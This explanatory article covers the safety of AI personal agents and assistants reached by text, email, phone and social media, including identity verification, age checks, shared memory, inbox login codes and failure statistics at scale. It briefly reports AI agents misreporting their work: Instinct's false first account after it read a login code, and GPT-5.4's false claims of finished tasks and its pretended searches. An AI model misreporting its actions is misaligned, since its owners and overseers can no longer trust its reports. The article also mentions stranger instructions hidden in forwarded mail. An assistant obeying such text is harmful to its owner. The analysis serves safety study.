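# Safety of AI systems deployed at scale through email, text, social media and phone

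## What changes when an AI can be reached like any other contact

An AI assistant deployed over email, text, social media or phone is a language model with its own contact address. People save its number or email address and write to it as they would to anyone else. Simple chatbots have worked like this for years. In 2026 several companies went further and released personal agents, which send email, make bookings, spend money and phone businesses on behalf of one user. The safety of such a service depends on the model, but also on the route the messages take and who else is in the conversation.

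### The path of one message

Suppose a woman in Ohio wants to move her dentist's appointment to Friday. She uses Messages on her iPhone to text the request to her "dot", the personal agent that OpenAI offers inside ChatGPT. She has already turned on texting in the dot's ChatGPT profile, as Engadget's *OpenAI now lets you text your Dot agent* (2026) describes.

A text sent to an AI over iMessage goes through Apple first. A channel is any route by which people reach the system or it reaches them, and the platform is the company that owns the channel, in this case Apple. Messages between iMessage users are normally end-to-end encrypted, so only the two ends of a conversation can read them. RCS, the newer texting standard that Android phones use, increasingly offers the same protection, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *ChatGPT gets all up in your iMessages*.

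The other end of this conversation is probably Linq rather than OpenAI, though. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) name Linq as the company that sends and receives texts for dots. Linq is a gateway that connects phone messaging to other companies' software. When a text arrives, Linq turns it into a web request and sends it to an address its customer has registered. Chat SDK, a toolkit for building chatbots, documents the usual setup, in which the customer holds one secret key for sending messages through Linq and another for checking that an incoming request really came from Linq. OpenAI's connection is presumably similar. Linq's software needs the words in readable form to pass them on, so the encryption most likely protects the text only as far as Linq.

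The text next reaches OpenAI, the provider, meaning the company that runs the AI system and answers for its behaviour. Its server has to work out whose dot the text is for and assemble what the model will read: the system prompt (standing instructions from the provider), the dot's stored memories, the recent conversation and the new text. The dot has the same memory and plugins in a text thread as in the app, so the model may already have the dentist's name. The model, GPT-6 Astra when dots launched, then produces either a reply or a request to use a tool. This job needs several tools, so the dot might check the calendar, look up the practice and draft an email to the receptionist, and the model runs again after each step. The answer returns by the same route, from OpenAI to Linq to Apple to the phone.

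Linq's *What happened when Caddy moved its assistant to texting* advertises a delay under 120 milliseconds and 99.95% uptime. If that delay is accurate, Linq adds little to the wait for a reply, but 99.95% uptime still allows about 4.4 hours of downtime a year. A failure at any one company between the user and the assistant can also interrupt the service. The Indian Express (2026) reported that Instinct, a rival agent, stopped answering on WhatsApp for part of a morning in November because payments to one supplier had failed.

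Platforms can also deliberately block AI services. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, barred competing AI services from WhatsApp's business interface, then let them back for a fee in March 2026. European Union antitrust regulators then ordered Meta to restore the earlier terms, according to The Indian Express. ChatGPT had already left WhatsApp on 15 January.

### How the channels differ

People can reach an AI through channels other than text, and they formed habits for each one long before any AI used it. The last column below describes what people usually do on each channel. Nobody seems to have measured what they do when the contact is an AI.

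| Channel | Who can start contact | Who can see it | What record remains | Expected reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Anyone with the address | Both mail companies, and anyone who gets a forwarded copy | A full copy in each mailbox | Hours, often a day |
| Text message | Anyone with the number | The carriers, for SMS; only the two ends, for iMessage and much RCS | The thread on each phone | Minutes |
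| Public social media | Any account holder | Everyone | The post, and screenshots that outlive it | Minutes to hours |
| Messaging app | Anyone with the number or username, within the platform's rules | The members of the chat, and the platform if it does not encrypt | The thread on each member's device | Minutes |
| Phone call | Anyone with the number | Whoever is on the line | The carrier's log; the words only if somebody records | At once |

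When one party to an exchange is an AI, its provider can also see the exchange, in every row of the table, and usually keeps a copy. The difference is biggest for phone calls, which used to leave no record of what anyone said. According to OpenAI's *1-800-ChatGPT*, the company stores calls to its public ChatGPT number, with transcripts, for a limited time and may review them to prevent abuse.

A user can also give an AI access to an encrypted message, and the person who wrote it may have no say. In X Chat, the messaging service of the social network X, a user can press on any message and ask the chatbot Grok about it. IBTimes UK's *Grok AI Comes to X Chat* reported that Grok then gets an unencrypted copy of that one message.

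A provider can restrict a channel more than the table suggests. Strangers can normally text any phone number, but OpenAI lets a dot exchange texts only with its owner.

### The products

Three of the services in this account are older and mostly answer questions. OpenAI opened its phone line, 1-800-CHATGPT, in December 2024, and TechRadar's *You can now message ChatGPT on WhatsApp* reported at the time that it worked from a landline. ChatGPT now has 1.2 billion weekly users across all ways of using it, according to iAfrica's *OpenAI Opens Its Dots AI Agent to ChatGPT Plus Subscribers*, but most of them presumably never call.

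Meta AI is built into Meta's apps, including WhatsApp. It passed a billion monthly users in May 2025 (Alwakeel News, *ميتا إيه آي" يتخطى المليار مستخدم شهريا*). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October 2026 that people use it on WhatsApp more than anywhere else. Grok, from Elon Musk's AI company, has been free to all X users since December 2024. The available user counts for Grok are old and hard to reconcile. IBTimes UK gave 178.6 million monthly users for May 2025 alongside a daily figure of only 6.7 million.

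The personal agents all came to the public in the second half of 2026.

Instinct, an assistant from a San Francisco startup, is a clear example of an AI that people reach as a contact. It has no app of its own, and people use it by SMS, WhatsApp and voice, according to NDTV Profit's *What Is Instinct?* (2026). The founder, Noah Shinn, started with about 200 friends and relatives, and in August each user got five invitations to hand out. By mid-September Instinct had more than 100,000 users, according to Al Bayan's *«إنستينكت».. مساعد شخصي ذكي أم حصان طروادة؟* (2026). That month its assistants also got email addresses and began placing calls, according to Сизов's *Вже значна кількість ШІ агентів може отримувати текстові повідомлення як звичайна людина* (2026), which surveys the growing number of agents that people can text.

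Meta released Muse on 8 September, in the US only, with a free basic version and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month (The Business Times, *Meta launches AI agent that can access other apps*). People talk to it in its own app or in WhatsApp. By 21 October, more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). Zuckerberg said about a quarter of users turn to it daily (Asianet Newsable, *Meta’s Muse Hits Over 10M Users Since Launch*), which would be roughly 2.5 million people.

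OpenAI released dots on 29 September to subscribers on ChatGPT's more expensive plans, and on 28 October it began a test of texting for US customers on the Pro plan. It extended dots to the Plus plan worldwide on 2 December (OpenAI, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). Plus costs $20 a month (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*).

SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, launched Grok Bot in August as a set of agents for computers and iPhones, open only to certain subscribers (TNW, *SpaceXAI launches Grok Bot as the agent race moves to office work*). Each bot has had its own email address since October, according to Teslarati's *How to use Grok Bot to block spam calls and texts* (2026). In early November, the bots began phoning US businesses. The company reported about 800,000 paid weekly users in October, according to Teslarati's *Grok Bot users hit with weekly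 limits early* (2026).

Users can't simply text Anthropic's Claude Duet from a contact list, unlike the other systems in this section. Anthropic (2026) opened it as a research preview on 21 October, and people use it through apps for iPhone and Android and on the web, as CNA's *Anthropic unveils Claude Duet AI agent app* reports. This section includes it because it connects to Gmail, Slack and thousands of other services, and through them to other people. US subscribers join a waitlist and Anthropic invites them in waves, according to CBS News' *Anthropic debuts Claude Duet personal AI agent. Here's what to know*.

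These counts measure different things (accounts, paying users in a week, people who ever tried it), and dots and Duet seem to have no public count. The difference in scale is still clear, since the agents have users in the hundreds of thousands or low tens of millions, while 3.64 billion people use Meta's apps alone each day. A company that owns a messaging app can put an agent in front of its users without them having to look for it.

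### Four differences from a separate app

To use a model through an ordinary app, a person has to find the app in a store, install it, create an account and agree to terms on a screen. Calling a phone number skips most of these steps. Someone who dials 1-800-CHATGPT needs no account and accepts OpenAI's terms by communicating with the service. OpenAI says the line is for people aged 13 and over, but a call has no sign-up page to ask the caller's age.

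An AI that people can contact without installing anything also comes without much of an interface. Muse gives users a full list of what it has done and plans to do, along with permissions for each connected service, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026). A plain text thread has no obvious place for either. The agents differ a good deal in this respect, since a dot's owner has to set up texting in ChatGPT first and can return to that interface later.

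Concurrency, the number of conversations the system holds at the same time, also changes. A human receptionist manages one phone call at a time, so a company that wants a thousand calls at once has to hire and train about a thousand people, and it will learn a lot about its mistakes along the way. An AI provider needs more computers instead, and computing capacity is a real limit at the moment. TheWrap's *For Meta, $10 Billion in Social Media-Related Legal Fees Is a Blip* reported that Zuckerberg said Muse's computing needs would slow its spread to other countries. SpaceXAI cut what Grok Bot users could do in a week because, in Musk's words, the cost was "unsustainably high relative to revenue".

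But companies can loosen this kind of limit quickly by spending more. Meta is building capacity to serve more than a billion people with Muse over the next few years and wants to make it over ten times cheaper to run within a year. Muse's conversations all run on the same model or instructions, so one mistake can become a shared failure, a fault that appears in many conversations at once.

The provider also knows less about who is using the AI. Signing in to an app ties a conversation to an account, which is often password-protected. On the ChatGPT phone line, OpenAI associates the conversation with the number that called. That number identifies a line, and a whole family may share a landline. Even from a mobile number, the provider can infer little about who is typing. A dot's owner links the number from inside her ChatGPT account, which is better, but the provider still can't tell her apart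 from a child who picks up her unlocked phone.

These systems also affect third parties, people who did not sign up for the system but whom it contacts or whose messages it reads, like the dentist's receptionist in the example. According to Al Bayan, one Instinct user can add the assistant to a group chat, where everybody else meets it too. A Grok Bot phones businesses whose staff had no warning. An agent with its own email address can get mail from anyone who learns the address, and OpenAI plans to give dots addresses soon. OpenAI's rule that a dot and its owner can text only each other protects outsiders on just that channel, because the dot can already draft emails to them.

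### The case for this kind of access

The case for these channels is that they serve many people better than an app does. Anyone who can send a text can use an assistant that takes texts, without learning any menus. Voice calls and SMS also work without a data plan, and a text will often get through where a web page won't load. That opens the service to people with a basic phone, a landline or a poor connection, and a voice line may suit people who find reading or typing hard.

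Keeping AI assistants inside apps for new smartphones is also unfair if it deepens technological inequality, as it could. MIT AI Risk Repository's *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2026), a summary of a 2024 paper by Iason Gabriel and colleagues, includes deeper technological inequality among the risks of AI assistants.

The ChatGPT phone line shows that such a service can exist. It takes calls from US and Canadian numbers and gives each caller 30 free minutes a month, though OpenAI may change that limit if capacity runs short. It is unclear how many callers lack a smartphone, so the line is stronger evidence that the access works than that the people who need it most are using it.

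Agents that make calls offer a different benefit, which is that they deal with businesses that still run on the phone and wait on the line so the user doesn't have to. Instinct can ring a restaurant that takes no online bookings. Teslarati's *Elon Musk’s Grok Bot is picking up the phone now* (2026) reports that one user, Peter Yang, had his Grok Bot call the internet company Comcast. The bot worked through the phone menu, turned down three upsells and used a competitor's price as leverage. The call took about 25 minutes and cut his bill from $84 to $45 a month. Another user recovered a $100 gift card after 51 minutes. Pleased customers chose to post these stories, so they are weak evidence about the average call. In at least one other case, the company's representative refused to cancel a subscription after learning that the caller was an AI.

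These agents are still largely unavailable to the people who most need access by ordinary phone. Texting a dot requires a phone with iMessage or RCS, and OpenAI at first offered it only to Pro subscribers in the US. Grok Bot starts at $30 a month. Muse has a free version, but it runs through an app or WhatsApp, which needs a data connection. Instinct works over SMS but requires an invitation. Someone with a landline and no subscription still gets only half an hour a month of conversation with ChatGPT.

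## How the system knows who is writing or calling

Before a dot can move the dentist's appointment in Ohio, OpenAI's server has to identify the text's sender as the dot's owner, using only the phone number or Apple address on the message. Other channels supply an email address or username instead, and each has its own checks against forgery. Those checks can establish which domain, phone line or account a message came from, but the provider still has to guess who was using it.

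### Email

Email's original design lets a sender put any address in the "From" line, including a false one. Three later standards deal with this, and the receiving mail server normally applies them before an assistant reads the message.

With SPF (Sender Policy Framework), the owner of example.com publishes a list of the internet addresses of machines that may send its mail, and the receiving server checks whether the connecting machine is on that list. But SPF checks a hidden return address, which can differ from the From line that people see. It also tends to fail on forwarded mail, because the forwarding server isn't on the list.

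With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending server signs the body and some of the headers with a secret key, and the receiving server checks the signature against a public key that the signing domain publishes. The signature usually remains valid when a message is forwarded. But a fraudster can validly sign a message with a domain they own while the From line shows a bank's domain.

DMARC, the newest of the three, ties both checks to the visible address. A message passes if

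(SPF passes and its domain matches the From line) or (DKIM passes and its domain matches the From line).

The domain's owner also publishes what receivers should do with a failure: deliver it anyway, treat it as suspicious or reject it.

If a message from maria@gmail.com passes the email authentication checks, they show that Google's servers sent it and that nobody altered the signed parts. The recipient has to rely on Google to ensure that it came from Maria's account and not another Gmail user's, and the checks don't show who had her password. They also don't cover the display name, so anyone can call themselves Maria Lopez. A lookalike domain such as examp1e.com will pass every check if its owner has set it up correctly.

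These limits matter more once an assistant has its own address. *How to set up a dedicated email address for your Muse* (Bell, 2026) explains how Muse users can already set one up and send it selected messages without handing over the whole inbox. OpenAI plans for dots to be copied into scheduling threads, according to the company announcements reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Release Notes* (2026). Everyone on such a thread may be a genuine sender, but only one of them owns the dot, so the system needs a separate rule about whose requests it will carry out. Forwarded messages are harder still, because DMARC covers the person forwarding but not the text they pasted or passed on, which could contain a stranger's instructions to the assistant.

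### Phone numbers

The calling side supplies the number shown on caller ID, and internet calling made it easy to supply a false one. Under STIR/SHAKEN, a pair of standards that US regulators have required on internet-based phone networks since 2021, the caller's carrier attaches a signed record of both phone numbers, the time and a grade of A, B or C. An A means the carrier knows its customer and knows that the customer may use the number. A B means it knows the customer but can't vouch for the number. A C means it knows only where the call entered its network, for example through a foreign gateway. The receiving carrier checks the signature and can pass the result along.

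Older network equipment can drop the signature, so a genuine call from a landline may arrive with no grade. A provider that refused ungraded calls would turn away some of the people a voice line is supposed to help.

STIR/SHAKEN covers only calls, and some bulk-messaging routes still let a sender fake the number on an SMS. iMessage is better protected because Apple registers a device to a number or address before the device can send from it. RCS has a similar registration step.

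Even a phone number that isn't spoofed may now belong to someone else. US carriers may give a disconnected number to a new customer after 45 days, and the new holder then passes every technical check. For *Security and Privacy Risks of Number Recycling at Mobile Carriers in the United States* (2021), Kevin Lee and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University sampled 259 numbers that two large carriers were offering to new customers. They found that 171 were still linked to someone's account on a popular website.

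In SIM swapping, an attacker persuades or bribes a carrier to move a victim's number to a SIM card the attacker holds. The victim's incoming calls and texts then go to the attacker. STIR/SHAKEN does not help, because the carrier believes the attacker's phone belongs to its customer and can give outgoing calls from it full ("A") attestation.

OpenAI's rules show why identifying users by phone number is awkward for a provider. In some countries people can open a ChatGPT account with only a phone number and reset the password by SMS. Because a stranger who later gets the number could also request a reset, OpenAI accepts one only from a device that has logged in to the account before, according to its *Phone only signups*. That should stop most recycled-number accidents and many SIM swaps, but it also locks out an honest user who has lost their only device. Users also can't move an account to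 a new number, according to OpenAI's *How to change the phone number associated with your account*, or unlink a number, according to the help page for its phone line. Someone who gives up a number may therefore leave it attached to an old account indefinitely.

OpenAI's Advanced Account Security is a stricter option. It replaces passwords with passkeys (cryptographic keys kept on a device) or physical security keys, and removes account recovery by email and SMS. Attackers who control a victim's phone number or inbox commonly use those recovery routes, according to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT advanced account security adds passkeys and hardware keys*. But a user who loses every key and backup code is permanently locked out, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Introduces Password-Free Login for Millions of ChatGPT Users*.

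### Social media accounts

A message on X or Instagram comes from a logged-in account, so the platform can be fairly sure which account sent it, but the writer may not be the person in the profile picture. Several employees may share a company's login, or a hijacker may have taken over a teenager's account. X's check mark does not prove identity either, since X sells it to subscribers. Usernames are also poor long-term identifiers, because people change them and others can sometimes take the old ones. It is safer for a provider to store the platform's permanent account number, where one is available. OpenAI avoids these problems in its own customer service, where it promises never to discuss account details over social media.

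### Open lines and bound accounts

Because a channel proves little about who is writing or calling, a provider has to choose whom the assistant will answer. ClawProviders' *Channel Capabilities*, an unofficial guide to the agent software OpenClaw, lists three settings for direct messages. With an allowlist, the assistant answers only senders the owner has approved. With pairing, an unknown sender receives a code, and the assistant doesn't handle their messages until the owner approves the code. With the open setting, the assistant handles every message.

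ChatGPT's phone line and WhatsApp contact are both open. The WhatsApp contact, which has returned in the European Economic Area, needs no account. An open line is fairly safe when it can't do much for the caller. OpenAI's separate AI phone support also takes calls from people without an account. OpenAI built it so that it can answer general questions but can't submit a request or start an account review, so a caller gains nothing by pretending to be someone else.

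A personal agent can't work that way, because it holds its owner's memories and can act in her accounts. When a dot's owner turns on texting in ChatGPT, she therefore has to enter her number, verify it and save the contact card that the dot sends, according to Diario TI's *Los dots de ChatGPT ya pueden escribir por iMessage y RCS*. OpenAI can then match an incoming text to her account by its number. The service works only in one-to-one threads, so the system never has to decide which member of a group chat is giving it instructions.

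OpenAI lets a dot and its owner text only each other, which limits the damage if the dot makes a mistake. It can't text her medical details to her boss, for example. But the rule keeps other people out only while the owner controls her number and phone. Someone who stole her number through a SIM swap could probably register it with iMessage on another device, and it is unclear whether OpenAI's system would detect this. The company told Engadget that it had done "extensive" penetration testing, in which testers try to break into a system, but that doesn't establish how the service handles a stolen number.

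Riskier actions require further checks. When a task needs approval, the dot texts the owner a link, and she approves it in the app. A thief who has the owner's number but not her ChatGPT login should be unable to approve the task, but a son who picked up her signed-in phone could. Purchases through ChatGPT Wallet, a payment feature for dots, also need a biometric check such as Face ID, according to OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026). It makes sense to accept a text thread as enough for conversation but require evidence about who is holding the phone before money is spent.

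Even when a phone number is linked to an account, the account may reveal little about its owner. OpenAI's guide for developers, *Safety best practices*, recommends that users register and log in, and adds that requiring a credit card or ID card reduces risk further. ChatGPT generally needs no phone verification, according to OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?*. When OpenAI does verify a number, it rejects landlines and internet phone numbers because it associates them with more fraud (*Can I use a premium number, landline, Google Voice, or other VoIP*). That makes bulk fake accounts more expensive, but it also means that a person can call ChatGPT from a landline and can't use the same landline to verify an account. An ordinary account still indicates that the person using it today is probably the one who set it up, though it may not show who that person is.

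### Age

OpenAI restricts dots to people aged 18 and over and its phone line to people aged 13 and over. An age limit is easier to enforce when users have accounts. The provider can ask for a date of birth, though children can lie about it. It may also have a payment card or a history of use, and it can ask for an ID document or a selfie when it has doubts. When someone calls from an unfamiliar number, the provider has only the number, the voice and what the caller says, and with a text it doesn't have the voice. The number can also make a child look like an adult, because parents usually buy their children's phone plans.

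Age prediction is meant to fill this gap by estimating age from behaviour. OpenAI introduced it in ChatGPT in January 2026. Its model uses signals such as how long the account has existed, the times of day the user is active, their patterns of use and the age they gave. When the estimate is uncertain, ChatGPT applies its protections for under-18s, and an adult given them by mistake can verify their age with a selfie.

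Most of those signals build up over weeks. A first-time caller has no account age or pattern of use, so the system would have to predict their age from a few minutes of speech. That may be enough to identify a nine-year-old, but not to reliably tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old. A landline shared by a family also produces a single history that mixes everyone's calls.

How errors can be corrected also depends on the channel. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 callers, 100 are under 18, and a model catches 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 10% of the adults. It flags 90 minors and 90 adults, and misses ten minors. In an app, the 90 adults can correct the error by taking a selfie. On a phone call, the provider would have to send them to a website, and some of them called to avoid using one. A provider that runs an open line can instead give every caller the protections meant for a teenager.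 That seems the better default because it doesn't require guessing callers' ages, though adults get somewhat less frank answers.

When a text thread is bound to an account, the dot takes the user's age from that account, which is enough when the owner is writing. If a 12-year-old picks up an adult owner's phone, the dot has good but misleading evidence that it is talking to an adult.

### Memory shared across channels

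The memory that a dot shares between texts and ChatGPT is convenient, but it means that a mistake about who is texting can also affect what the dot says in ChatGPT. Suppose the woman in Ohio has a son who uses her phone to ask for help with a crash diet. The dot may save the diet as hers. The next day, when she plans meals in ChatGPT on her laptop, it suggests 900 calories, even though she is properly logged in to her own account.

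Information can also leak in the opposite direction, because someone using the least secure channel may be able to learn what the memory has stored from the others. If the mother has discussed a redundancy with ChatGPT on that laptop, her son may be able to find out about it by text, even though he could never have opened the laptop.

A provider could store each memory with the channel it came from, and refuse to bring up health or money by text until the owner confirms in the app. It is not clear how far any of the companies do this. One advantage of shared memory is that an owner who deletes the false diet in one place removes it everywhere.

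The server could also make a worse error by matching a message to the wrong account, so that the model reads a stranger's records. Something like this seemed to happen at Instinct, when the assistant told a user about a photo he had not sent. Noah Shinn, the founder, replied that the model had hallucinated the photo, or made it up, and that it had not leaked from someone else's account.

Both explanations fit what the user saw. Models do invent things, and a description of a made-up photo can sound as specific as a description of a real one. To tell which explanation is right, an investigator needs the log of everything the model read before it replied. Finding another user's photo in the log would mean the system leaked it, and finding no photo would mean the model invented it. Only the provider has that log, so outsiders have to rely almost entirely on what Shinn says.

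Meta faced the same question on a larger scale. One of its employees was discussing fishing conditions with Muse when it listed balances for accounts at Capital One and Charles Schwab, though he had never shared his bank details. Others received messages about childcare requests they hadn't made and products they hadn't ordered, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta's Muse AI Accessed Signal Messages in Tests*, which retells a Reuters investigation. Reuters could not establish whether the financial details belonged to other users or were invented. Meta blamed hallucination for many of these messages and said it had dealt with the problem. That may be right, but Meta has an obvious reason to prefer an explanation that involves no breach, so an outside check of the logs would be very useful.

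### Login codes in the inbox

Many websites treat control of an inbox as proof of identity. When someone logs in to ChatGPT from a new device, OpenAI may email a six-digit code to the registered address, and whoever enters it gets access (OpenAI, *Why am I being asked to verify my login*). Other sites email a "magic link" that logs the user in when they click it, without a password (Stytch, *Email magic links*). Password resets usually work similarly.

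An assistant that can read a person's inbox can get into many of the accounts registered to that address. The person may not realize that sharing her email also gives the assistant access to her shopping and social media accounts, and possibly her bank account.

Instinct showed that this can happen in practice. The assistant read a login code, and its first description of what it had done was false. The false description is arguably more serious than reading the code, because people who use an assistant by text learn what it did mainly by asking it. If its answers are unreliable, they have no easy way to find out which accounts it has entered. An automatic software log outside the model's control would solve this.

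The companies have handled codes differently. When Meta launched Muse, it said that its email connector would filter out one-time codes, password-reset links and login links. Grok Bot reads codes from a connected Gmail or Outlook account or from its own mailbox. According to 凤凰网's *验证码拦不住个人Agent了* (2026), Dots originally left codes to the user, but since 8 November a dot can use a code sent to a connected inbox, and the owner can allow this once or always. Some users soon asked whether "always" could apply to a single website and account. That limit would be useful, because a blanket permission covers accounts the owner hasn't thought about.

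An agent with its own mailbox can open new accounts. 凤凰网 reports that in October one user had a Grok Bot try to sign up for three AI services using the bot's own email address. The bot succeeded with Perplexity. It couldn't log in to Claude because it couldn't retrieve the link behind the login button in Claude's email. It got into ChatGPT, but ChatGPT disabled the account within half an hour, for unknown reasons.

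Password managers can let an agent log in without going through the inbox. With 1Password's connection to Claude, the model requests a login, the user approves it with a fingerprint or face, and 1Password enters the password or one-time code directly into the web page. The model never sees either, according to Android Authority's *You can now let Claude handle your passwords* (2026). Dots and Muse can now use 1Password too. However, an agent can still do damage once it is inside the account.

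1Password's fingerprint check also helps only if the agent can't log in through the owner's email instead. An agent that reads every email can use the login codes sent there, which don't require a fingerprint. If a dot's owner has chosen "always allow" for emailed codes, a SIM swapper who can text the dot might be able to have it log in somewhere for him without learning her email password.

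## How risk grows when there is no limit on simultaneous users

A call centre can take only as many calls at once as it has clerks on shift. Clerks get tired, so their shifts end after about eight hours, and each team usually has a supervisor who listens to some of the calls. Clerks also make different mistakes. One misreads dates and another forgets to confirm the address, and each mostly affects their own callers.

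An AI assistant isn't limited by staff numbers and doesn't tire over a shift, though its answers can get worse late in a very long conversation. Its provider can still supervise it, but supervision doesn't automatically grow with use. A call centre that doubles its clerks normally hires more supervisors too, while an AI provider can double its conversations without adding anyone to check them. If one reviewer could read 500 messages a day, a service with 500 million daily messages would need a million reviewers to read everything.

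The same model answers everyone, so mistakes also lose most of their variety. Human clerks share only some mistakes, such as those that come from a common script.

### Counting expected failures

The expected number of failures in a day is

users × messages per user per day × failure rate per message.

Suppose 50 million people each send an assistant 10 messages a day, and it fails once per million messages. That makes 500 million messages and 500 failures a day, or about one every three minutes. A human clerk with the same failure rate who took 50 calls a day would make one mistake in about 80 years of work.

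Even if the failure rate stays the same, the number of failures grows with the number of users. Meta's Muse has roughly 2.5 million daily users, so assuming one failure a day per 100,000 daily users, it would have 25 failures a day. If the billion people Meta is building for all used Muse daily, it would have 10,000.

One failure per million is also optimistic for many kinds of failure. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 misbehaved in real ChatGPT conversations, as graded by another model. Out of every 100,000 replies, 3.7 gave unsafe help with self-harm or suicide, and about 259 falsely claimed to have finished work. At 500 million replies a day, those rates would mean 18,500 replies with unsafe help and about 1.3 million with false claims each day. GPT-5.4 is no longer OpenAI's newest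 model, the grader makes mistakes, and many of these failures probably did little harm. False claims of finished work are a particular concern for personal agents, though, because the owner of a dot may have no other quick way to know whether it moved her appointment.

Reported failure rates also depend on the unit counted. A dot may run its model ten times to complete one request. If one run in a million fails, about ten requests in a million will contain a failure, so a provider that reports failures per run will seem ten times safer than an equally safe provider that reports them per request.

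A provider may also want to know the chance of seeing any failure at all. If each message fails independently with probability p, then each succeeds with probability 1 − p, and all n of them succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

At a rate of one failure per million messages, the chance of at least one failure is 0.1% for 1,000 messages, 63% for a million and 99.3% for five million, which the service in the example handles in under 15 minutes. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) states that large-scale use can turn low-probability events into "eventual certainties".

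Real messages don't all carry the same risk. A request for a recipe is much less likely to go wrong than a request about mixing cleaning products. With a separate probability for each message, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), and a few dangerous messages can account for most of the total risk.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this pattern to predict failures that a small test would miss. They estimated the chance of a harmful answer to each test question, even when the model usually refused. The highest of these chances rose predictably as they added questions, so they fitted a line to the ten highest and extended it. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Such forecasts are useful, but an error of that size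 could mean 5,000 failures a day when 500 were predicted. The method also assumes that later questions resemble the test questions, and attackers have a strong incentive to ask different ones.

Risk can grow faster than use. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, analysed harmful tasks that take several steps, each with a small chance p of success. If every failed attempt sends the agent back to the start, its chance of finishing k steps within B attempts is about Bp^k, so doubling the attempts doubles the risk. If the agent keeps its progress, the chance is about (Bp)^k/k!, so doubling the attempts on a four-step task multiplies the risk by sixteen. An assistant that remembers earlier conversations may be closer to the second case, and someone who can open many conversations at once can make many attempts.

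### What a clean test can show

Before launch, a provider can run test conversations and count the failures. If it finds none in n independent tests, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It comes from asking how high the failure rate could be while still leaving a 5% chance of a clean result:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

For small p, the left side is close to e^(−np), and e^(−3) is about 0.05. So np is about 3, and p is about 3/n.

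Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied this reasoning to tests in which people try to make a model misbehave. The first four test sizes below are Kaur's, and the last comes from the same formula. The right-hand column shows how many failures a day a service handling 500 million messages daily could still have after passing each test.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed | Failures a day at that rate |
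|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 5 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 500,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 50,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 5,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | 500 |

The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 items. AdvBench, one of the best known, has 520, so a system that passes every item could still have a failure rate of about 1 in 174. Kaur considers such tests good evidence about common failures. But to show that the service in the example would have fewer than one failure a day, a provider would need to run about 1.5 billion tests without a failure, as many as the messages the service handles in three days. Much of the testing for very rare failures inevitably happens after launch.

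The test conversations also have to resemble real ones. Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. The predicted failure rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low and concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. The researchers traced most of that error to differences between the simulation and the live service.

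Such differences are harder to avoid with personal agents, because a realistic test has to simulate the user's inbox and calendar and update them when the agent acts. Some evidence from coding agents is encouraging. When researchers used a model to simulate the agents' tools and gave it enough background material, another model could barely distinguish the simulated results from real ones.

A new kind of failure is harder to rule out than one testers already look for. Williams and colleagues checked about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 and found no new kind of misbehaviour. The rule of three would put the upper limit on the rate of any new kind near 0.0004%, but they claimed to rule out only new kinds above about 0.003%. They assumed that their automated audit would reliably detect a new kind only after ten examples, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds at once. At 500 million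 messages a day, a failure with a rate just under 0.003% would happen about 14,000 times daily.

Testers are also tempted to check the results repeatedly and stop as soon as the numbers look good. Stopping this way invalidates an ordinary 95% limit, which assumes that they fixed the number of tests beforehand. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a limit that remains valid however often testers look. It applies to the chance that the next conversation will contain a type of failure they haven't yet seen, which falls as they find more types. A provider could keep testing until that chance drops below a threshold it chose in advance. The basic method assumes that the test tasks come from the same mix as real use, and an extension handles a different mix if the testers know how it differs.

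### When many conversations fail together

The rule of three assumes that one failure doesn't make another more likely. That is often wrong for conversations that share a model and a system prompt. The correlation between failures in two conversations, ρ, is 0 when the failures are unrelated and 1 when the conversations always fail together.

To see what correlation does, count each of N conversations as 1 if it fails and 0 if it doesn't. The variance, a measure of how widely results spread around their average, is p(1 − p) for one conversation. The variance of the total adds these up, and also adds ρp(1 − p) for every ordered pair of different conversations. There are N(N − 1) such pairs, so

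variance = Np(1 − p) + N(N − 1)ρp(1 − p) = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ].

A system that handles a million conversations a day and fails in 1 of every 100,000 averages 10 failures a day, whether or not the failures are correlated. If they were independent, the standard deviation would be about 3, and most days would have between 4 and 16 failures. Even a correlation of 0.001 between failures in any two conversations raises the standard deviation to about 100, because it applies to every pair of conversations, and a million conversations make about 500 billion pairs.

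The daily number of failures can't fall below zero, so a standard deviation of 100 around an average of 10 means that failures are concentrated on a few days. One pattern that fits these numbers almost exactly is 99 days without failures, followed by one day on which a shared fault causes 1,000. A support team that expects ten complaints a day would receive none for about three months and then more than it could handle.

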